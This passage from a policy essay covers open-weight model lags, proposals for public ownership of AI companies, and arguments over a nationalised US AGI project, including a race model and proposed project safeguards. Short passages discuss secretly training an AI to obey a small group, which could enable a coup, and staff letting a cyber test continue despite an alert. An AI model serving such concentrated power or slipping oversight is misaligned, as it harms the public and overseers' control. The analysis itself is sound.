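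How much less an open model can do after a given lag depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the longest task that the best model can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles in length every four months. The best closed model can then complete tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as an open model that is L months behind. The table applies this formula to each estimate of the lag, although hacking and visual reasoning may not improve at that rate.

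| Measure | Lag | Ratio of closed to open task length |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 2 |
| Cyber tasks, 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months | 2–3.4 |
| Cyber tasks, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months | 2.8–5.7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 3.4 |

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, an open model with a four-month lag can complete eight-hour tasks when the best closed model can complete 16-hour ones. A year later, the figures are 64 and 128 hours. The ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from one working day to eight. If AI begins to speed up AI research and task length doubles every month, the same lag means a ratio of 16.

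Because of the lag, companies have roughly four to seven months after a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders now have less time than before. Four months may be enough for a large bank but not for a small hospital with old equipment.

If the lag were still a few months when AGI arrived, anyone with enough chips could run an open equivalent soon after the first company built one. That is a large assumption, because the estimates compare released models, and companies have stronger ones in their laboratories. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Some open developers may rely on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and they would have nothing to copy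 if a company used its AGI only internally.

### Chinese open models

Chinese companies now release most of the strongest open models. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but not in the world. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai gain users abroad by publishing weights, since foreign companies can run the models without sending data to China or relying on a Chinese service to stay available.

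These releases weaken the case for an American ban on open weights. A ban would stop Meta from releasing them, but copies of Chinese models would remain on computers worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips for training the next model are easier to control than files anyone can copy.

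The supply of open Chinese models depends on the Chinese government. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and some observers took this as settled policy. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. A European company that avoids American providers by using Chinese weights can keep the models it has, but it cannot be sure of getting new ones.

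### Chips, hosting and the next model

Openness reduces dependence on the company that built a model. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, so a small firm could run it in its own office. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and the model uses only about a twentieth of its parameters at a time. Serving thousands of customers takes a data centre, but at least seven companies already rent out access to the model, and customers can move between them.

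Openness does not reduce dependence on chip makers. *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion article, notes that every downloaded model still needs a chip to run on and that Nvidia makes most of those chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI should be great for chips. Nvidia also publishes open models, and in July it joined Meta, Microsoft and 22 other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The companies may believe what they wrote, but Nvidia also gains chip customers when models are cheaper.

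Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the best-known site for finding open models. It confirmed the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia would have little reason to close a site that creates demand for its chips, but it could give more prominence to models that run best on its own hardware, or make the site harder to use for developers who prefer a competitor's. Users who disliked this could go elsewhere, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute the weights of Muse Spark Open, but those three are among the large companies that openness is supposed to make people less dependent on.

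Openness does least to reduce developers' dependence on a company to train the next model. Developers who had built products on Llama could keep using it when Meta released Muse Spark with closed weights, but they had no claim on the new model. Zuckerberg's plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence requires Meta, other leading developers and cloud companies to build enough computing power to devote most of it to people's own goals. Those companies would decide how to divide it, even if they published their models' weights.

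## Proposals to give the American public shares in AI companies

Anyone who downloads an open model gets a copy of it but no share in the company that trained it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and President Trump each suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. They disagreed about how much the public should own and whether it should get voting rights as well as money.

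### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

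The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. It also covers companies that provide AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, or advanced robotics, so both OpenAI and Nvidia would pay it.

The bill would require companies with other businesses to separate them from AI within 90 days. The separated AI company could not finance other businesses, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them. Google runs its search engine, advertising and AI models on shared infrastructure, and it is hard to see how it could divide them in that time. The bill also forbids companies in other businesses from holding an AI company, but it does not specify whether a minority stake counts as holding one. If it does, Microsoft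 would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google theirs in Anthropic.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He considers this material a public resource, like the oil that pays for the state funds of Alaska and Norway. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute's reply that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. Much of the training data belongs to individual authors, many of them outside the United States. Sanders has a good case that the companies owe something for the data, but it supports paying authors, or Nick Bostrom's idea of shareholders worldwide, better than it supports equal payments to Americans.

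BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill, S. 4825, and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance of passing. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump could veto a new version.

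### The commission

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would appoint seven commissioners with the Senate's consent. Four, including the chair, would come from lists provided by the Senate majority leader, and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy and national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

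The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the names on the lists as bipartisan, but the bill does not guarantee this. The majority leader and the Speaker often belong to the same party. They must consult the senior minority member of a committee for five of the seats, but they need not follow the advice, and they need not consult anyone for the chair and vice-chair.

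The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. It would place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors could put the five goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The goals can conflict, and the bill does not rank them, so commissioners could cite public safety to delay a dangerous model or the company's solvency to release it.

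The commission would publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders would know more about how the public's representatives voted than they now know about Anthropic's trust.

### The 5% proposal

OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The plan proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing a more specific version with the Trump administration, in which each leading American AI company would put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*).

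The Alaska Permanent Fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. It has over $89 billion in assets, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaska's fund spreads its money across many industries, whereas a fund made up of AI shares would lose much of its value if the AI industry did badly, and the people it paid might be losing money elsewhere at the same time.

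Intel is the main precedent for a government stake. In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the struggling chipmaker for about 10% of its stock, with no seat on the board. Days earlier, Trump had called for the chief executive's resignation. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That left the government with a paper gain of about $32 billion, or about $94 per American.

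Intel received money for its shares, whereas OpenAI has apparently proposed giving its shares away. OpenAI may want the public to benefit, as Altman has argued, but it also had reason to want the government's goodwill, because the White House had just asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

The talks have not led to an announced deal. The *Financial Times* described them as early conversations, and it was unclear whether other companies supported the idea. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When TIME asked Trump that autumn whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

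The administration also has to decide who would hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them in savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24. Trump ordered a plan for such a fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported in June that nobody had set one up. DeHaven says an executive order cannot create one, so the 5% proposal would probably need an act of Congress.

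### What the funds would pay

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would cost $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) should say "a Year".) If a 50% stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion.

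OpenAI's shares alone would bring in very little. The company was worth $852 billion in March 2026. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, after originally seeking $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026).

| Fund's holding | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $205 |
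| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $102 | $20 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $6 | $1 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $9 | $2 |

The last column is included because a 5% payout is very high for a fund that relies on dividends. Large American companies typically pay shareholders a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. The Sanders bill bars any payment to the public that would require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

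Companies must pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so a fund that owned half of them would receive $350 billion only if they paid out $700 billion in total. That is nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital investment in 2026. Paying $1,000 per person would require either enormous profits or far less investment. Congress would also have to approve the payments, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

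The $7 trillion estimate is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $2.75 trillion together in November, counting Anthropic's stock options and similar rights, so about four-fifths of the $14 trillion must come from other companies. Part of that share presumably comes from the AI divisions of large technology firms, which have no market price of their own. The estimate also assumes that share prices would not fall when investors learned of the tax.

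### Money and control

A government can take a share of a company's profits without controlling its decisions, as the U.S. government did with Intel. In 2025 the U.S. government also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions but gives it no share of the profits.

| Design | Public's share of profits | Public's say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half the votes, and as many directors as they can elect |
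| 5% of each leading company | 5% | Terms not published |
| Intel stake | About 10% | No board seat |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None from the golden share | Veto over some decisions |
| Tax on AI profits | Set by Congress | None |
| Law restricting AI | None | Rules for every company |

The 5% proposal would give the public some money but almost no control, even if the shares had votes. At OpenAI, a foundation appoints the directors through a special class of shares. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote all public investors combined. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

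His bill would only partly do this. With half of the votes, the fund could block a merger or any other proposal that needs a majority, but it would need other votes to pass one. Companies also make many important decisions without a shareholder or board vote. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the cyber test continue, and directors from the fund would probably not have heard about it. They would first need the support of at least one other director to make the company report such events to the board.

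Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Senate candidate's platform, backs the bill but would also have the public choose a majority of each board (half the seats plus one). The board could then dismiss the chief executive or halt a release even if every private shareholder objected. This comes close to nationalisation, although investors would still receive half of the profits.

The bill could also disrupt existing safeguards. The Treasury would receive new shares in the same proportions as the company's existing classes. Read literally, this includes the shares through which OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors. The fund would then hold half of each special class and could block the foundation or the trust from electing anyone. This would be an improvement if the commission cared more about safety than the current holders do, but if it cared less, it would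 weaken two bodies meant to protect the public.

The fund also could not easily organise a slowdown across the industry. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, or in ways that have that effect. This protects customers from a government-run cartel, but voting for the same six-month pause at every company might break the rule. The commission might then have to seek a pause at one company at a time, and that company's rivals could overtake it in the meantime.

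In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban would apply to every developer in the country at once and would not require the government to own anything. But it would not give the public any money, and Congress would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to enforce the ban.

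### The government as owner and regulator

The federal government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, DeHaven argues that it cannot remain neutral if it also owns shares in them, and compares it to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The government could hesitate to punish the companies it had invested in, or favour them over their competitors.

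The size of the stake matters a great deal. Suppose a safety rule delays several new models and AI shares fall by 10%. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion on paper, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. A 5% fund would lose $70 billion, and the payment would fall by $10. Voters would hardly notice a $10 drop, but politicians might expect them to be angry about a $100 one.

The government already has an interest in AI companies' profits because it taxes them at 21%. Owning 5% of a company would also entitle it to 5% of the remaining 79%, raising its total claim on profits to about 25%. Owning half, as the Sanders bill proposes, would raise the claim to about 60%. A small stake would therefore add little to the government's existing conflict of interest, while the Sanders bill would make it much worse.

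Supporters of public ownership can answer that private shareholders have a worse conflict of interest, because they collect the profit from a risky release while other people bear much of the harm. A fund that represented every American would have a reason to consider both the profit and the harm. But citizens would see the fund's payments every year, while the main benefit of caution, preventing accidents, would be hard to see. The fund's managers would therefore find it easier to defend a large payment than an expensive delay.

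Nvidia is a current example of how an administration's roles can overlap. The White House helped to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive in 2026 and was then discussing a government stake in the company. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that outside institutions manage his investments independently. The Capitalist's *Trump's plan for the US to take a stake in Nvidia* reports that the administration had not formally approached the company. Trump said on 23 November that he worried about accusations of insider trading.

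### Bailouts and presidential power

A government that owns half of an industry may feel obliged to rescue it. The Sanders bill forbids the fund to help an insolvent AI company or keep one from failing. That rule covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from the general budget, as it did for banks in 2008. Sanders's office says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public's payments would shrink, and people who relied on them would ask Congress to act.

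The commission would also concentrate power in seven people, who would hold half of the votes in every large American AI company. Four of them could form a majority. The Sanders bill would let the President dismiss them only on three grounds, but this may protect them less than it appears to. Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, although the law allowed dismissal only on the same three grounds. A President who could replace commissioners at will would in effect control the fund's votes.

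Other parts of the bill would make a White House takeover harder. Congressional leaders would control the lists, so in 2027 Trump would have to choose from names that Democrats had picked. But the bill sets no deadline for the leaders to submit lists or for the Senate to confirm nominees, so a dispute could leave the commission with too few members to function. The government's existing stakes have even fewer safeguards. The Trump administration acquired them without congressional approval, according to DeHaven, and Mint reports that nobody serves as chief investment officer for the whole portfolio.

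### The effect on investment

The tax would halve existing shareholders' stake in each company, and investors would expect Congress to do the same to the next successful industry. Reason magazine calls the tax a seizure of property. Owners would probably sue, arguing that whatever the bill calls the payment, it takes property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

The tax would also make it more expensive to raise money later, because a company would have to match every new share it sold with a free one for the fund. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after paying the tax, with private shareholders and the fund owning $500 billion each. If it then sells new shares for $100 billion, the company is worth $1.1 trillion and the fund's half is worth $550 billion. The fund's $50 billion gain comes from the earlier private shareholders, who lose half of what the company raised.

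Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, which would make them more fragile. Paying employees in shares would carry the same extra cost.

A start-up approaching $200 million in yearly AI revenue would have a reason to stop growing, since its owners would lose half of the company if it passed that threshold. The large companies could also compete less, because one owner with half of each would gain little when one took customers from another. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* treats the bill as a threat to competition in AI as a whole.

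Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he may not see all of the lost investment as a drawback. Less money would mean smaller training runs and perhaps more time for safety work. But the bill would not slow Chinese developers. It would still tax American companies that moved abroad on paper and kept their managers in the United States, but it could not stop investors from backing foreign competitors.

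### Shares without votes

A smaller fund with non-voting shares, like the one Kalash defends, would avoid several of these problems. The President could not use it to run the companies, and private investors would lose much less. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may own no more than 10% of any listed company. Congress could also place the managers outside the Treasury. A bill to study a national fund would have the Federal Reserve host the study commission to keep it independent (Office of Rep. Morgan McGarvey, 2025).

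Having independent managers run the fund would not remove the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them, because Congress and voters would still know that strict rules could reduce the payments. The fund could limit this conflict by holding shares across the whole economy, so that AI made up only part of its value. Regulators could also work without any information about the fund's holdings or any duty to protect them.

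A tax could share the money made from AI without the government owning shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains to support people who lose their jobs to AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI firms for the same purpose. Shares have the advantage that the public gains when a company's value rises, even before it makes a profit. But a fund that never sells its shares cannot spend that gain and would have to wait for dividends, much as the Treasury waits for taxable profits.

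## A single AGI project run by the United States government

Even if a public fund owned half of every large AI company, the companies would still compete with one another. Some people want the American government to end that competition and build AGI itself. This would combine nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or effective control of a private company, with a centralised project, in which one organisation does all frontier training for a country or alliance. The two can also happen separately, since a government can own an industry and still keep rivals within it. For example, the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952, at Livermore in California, to compete with the one at Los Alamos.

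### The forecast and the recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, made the idea famous, mainly as a forecast. He expected that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He thought they would decide it did, because private laboratories could not keep Chinese spies out and a start-up's chief executive should not command a decisive weapon. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his scenario as a voluntary consortium of laboratories and cloud companies, organised by the government. But companies that need export licences, power connections and federal contracts might not feel free to refuse.

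In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, so private firms would still have done much of the work. Private firms also did much of the work on the original Manhattan Project. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant, while the government decided what DuPont would build and who could know about it.

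The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. But the mission does not aim to build AGI or prevent anyone else from doing so, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among its partners. It gives the government more experience with AI, while the companies continue to train frontier models.

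### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Vikram Khanna's *Who should own AI?*, in The Business Times, summarises their case and then rejects it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power a city or destroy one. They also worry that a few firms will turn economic power into political power, and they think the public deserves a return on decades of publicly funded research. Baig puts the question more loosely in *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast, asking whether the state should own AI or at least hold a substantial part of its equity. Holding equity would give the public a return, but the safety argument requires the state to control AI.

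The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies without paying for them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. It cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and treats this threshold as permission to harm up to 50. This is unfair, since criminal and liability law would still cover smaller harms. Ackerman argues more convincingly that outsiders cannot tell whether predictions of catastrophe are sincere or a sales pitch, because they cannot see into the laboratories. After readers took the column as a call for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the issue was sovereignty and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take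 over the companies.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts for national defence and direct scarce supplies to those contracts. It could create a near-monopoly without a change of ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a government project could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. The Act is poorly suited to seizing companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At their November valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.75 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government collects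 in a year.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes that the government wait until investors reject the two companies and they become cheap, then turn them into agencies that produce AI as a public good. One part would handle research and products and be run like the national laboratories, with oversight from Congress, while the other would operate the computing infrastructure. Investors have not rejected either company so far. A government could also own only the infrastructure. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how Congress refused to let Henry Ford take over a federal dam and factories in Alabama, and later gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, control of the region's hydroelectricity. A public owner of the largest data centres could refuse to host a dangerous training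 run without having to manage any researchers.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that both would let officials choose which firms and technical ideas to support, when nobody can know in advance which will work. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The AI Now Institute, which is usually much more critical of technology companies, also warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

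Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) adds that serious people once thought Facebook's dominance would last unless the government intervened, but teenagers left the platform. Competition proved those people wrong because rivals had years to attract Facebook's users. If the first company to build AGI gained a decisive advantage within months, its rivals might not have time to catch up.

Khanna objects that governments can restrict access to uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. He accepts that the nuclear comparison is strongest for frontier models, and it is stronger there than he suggests, because a data centre large enough to train one is hard to hide. He also expects a nationalised laboratory to develop AI more slowly and to make it safer but less capable. Many people who fear AGI would accept that trade-off, provided no foreign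 developer overtook the laboratory.

Some industry leaders have taken the prospect seriously. Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). In June Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that the government would nationalise their companies (Fortune (2026)). Palantir sells software to the government, and Karp's warning was partly a rebuke to AI companies that say office work will end but are reluctant to work with the military.

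### A model of the race

The strongest technical argument for a single project is that it would have no domestic rivals to race against. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published in 2013, expresses this argument mathematically. In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

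A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind which team wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ. The second team can win only by taking at least Δ less safety than the leader. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The first is larger as soon as s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader takes as much safety as it can without tempting the second team to undercut it:

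s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because the leader's victory is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get from losing.

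| Lead | Risk at enmity 0.25 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best team is ahead by 1/3 on average when there are two teams and by 1/6 when there are five. At an enmity of 1, the average risk therefore rises from 67% to 83%. A team with no competitors can take full precautions, which eliminates the risk.

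In the model, teams that know their own and each other's capabilities take more risks than teams that know neither, because a team that can see its rival just behind knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. Publishing capabilities helps outsiders check on a developer but may intensify the race.

Merging the American companies would still leave an American project and whatever China was doing, and the enmity between two governments may be greater than that between two American companies. Suppose the merger raises the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises the enmity from 0.5 to 1. The risk then rises from 40% to 60%, even though there are fewer teams and the leader is further ahead.

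The model leaves out regulation, though a regulator could reduce the danger without a merger by setting a minimum level of safety for everyone. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, but a lone project that did not know how to control AGI would be dangerous at any speed. Finally, the model counts a victory as safe if the AI works as its owner intends, even if the owner is a dictator.

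### Whether to race China

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the view that a country should race to AGI out of self-interest. They model the race as a game between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

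They reject these payoffs because racing makes an accident or a preventive war more likely, and either would harm the winner too. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to hold back, it does better to hold back as well, and gets 3. If it expects the rival to race, it does better to race, because it would otherwise get nothing.

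Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If they are right, a public American Manhattan Project with the declared aim of winning the race could start it. If they are wrong, waiting would give China time to get ahead. American officials cannot easily tell which is true, because they cannot count AI capabilities from the air as they can missiles.

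### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single centralised project for the West, which the American government would probably lead, with several separate projects. Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the research note.

They expect a single project to reduce the pressure on Western developers to race each other, though perhaps by less than the model of Armstrong and his co-authors implies. Teams inside one project can still compete. Separate companies also have reasons to check each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and regulation could restrain the worst of their competition.

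The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips should speed up the project and lengthen its lead, giving it more time for precautions. But bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might centralise its own work or try harder to obstruct the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause near the end, even with a comfortable lead.

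Centralising could strengthen or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's own protection, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that it would also be a more tempting target, so it would face stronger attacks, perhaps sooner. A very large project might also have more buildings and staff to protect than several small ones combined. The government could instead require strict security from every company, or provide it. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would probably be better at keeping model weights from terrorists and criminals than from China, which has the means and motive to keep trying to steal them.

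Critics of a single project worry most that it would concentrate power. With several projects, several groups would understand the technology well enough to notice if one of them abused it, and would gain by saying so. Companies that compete for customers also have to sell their best systems, so the rest of the world gets to use them. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would work more closely with the President, and someone could more easily train its AI in secret to obey a small group, because few outsiders would have the skills to find out. In the extreme case, this could make a coup possible.

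A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. It might let many companies adapt and sell its models, and Congress could forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly can stop selling them whenever its owner changes the policy. They have seen no plan that explains what would make a project obey its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

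They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" and say that readers shouldn't feel sure it would be good. Part of their reasoning looks weaker now, because they assumed in 2024 that regulating the race between Western companies was fairly feasible, yet by late 2026 the main federal arrangement for AI safety was a voluntary accord. Their warning about power does not depend on that assumption and would apply even to a careful, secure project.

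### Secrecy and safeguards

The original Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Congress paid for it through budget lines that hid its purpose, and only a few congressional leaders learned of it before the war ended. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became President in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos had already told the Soviet Union a great deal about the bomb.

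Secrecy also made it harder to reconsider the project's purpose. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that it would not, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left for that reason. In July 1945 seventy scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering it terms of surrender, but the petition went through official channels and did not reach him in time. An AGI project founded to beat China could likewise continue even if the Chinese threat turned out to be smaller than expected.

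Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does.

| Safeguard | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous capabilities to its leaders quickly and protect staff who dissent |
| Pause protocols | Stop at thresholds set in advance, with both engineers and leaders able to call a halt |
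| Board oversight | Obtain a technical board's approval before training new models or giving them wider permissions |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check its precautions and estimate the chance of a catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Follow rivals' progress and prepare for theft, military threats or an internal power grab |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, perhaps through the chips themselves |
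| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up AI research, and direct some of it to safety |

The first safeguard has a good precedent. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent intelligence to the President, and within a year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system could have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when staff let its cyber test continue despite an alert.

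The project would also report at regular intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grew by a fixed factor. OpenAI's published framework set this factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If effective computing power grew a hundredfold, engineers would report six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. More frequent reports are worth the extra work when abilities can appear without warning.

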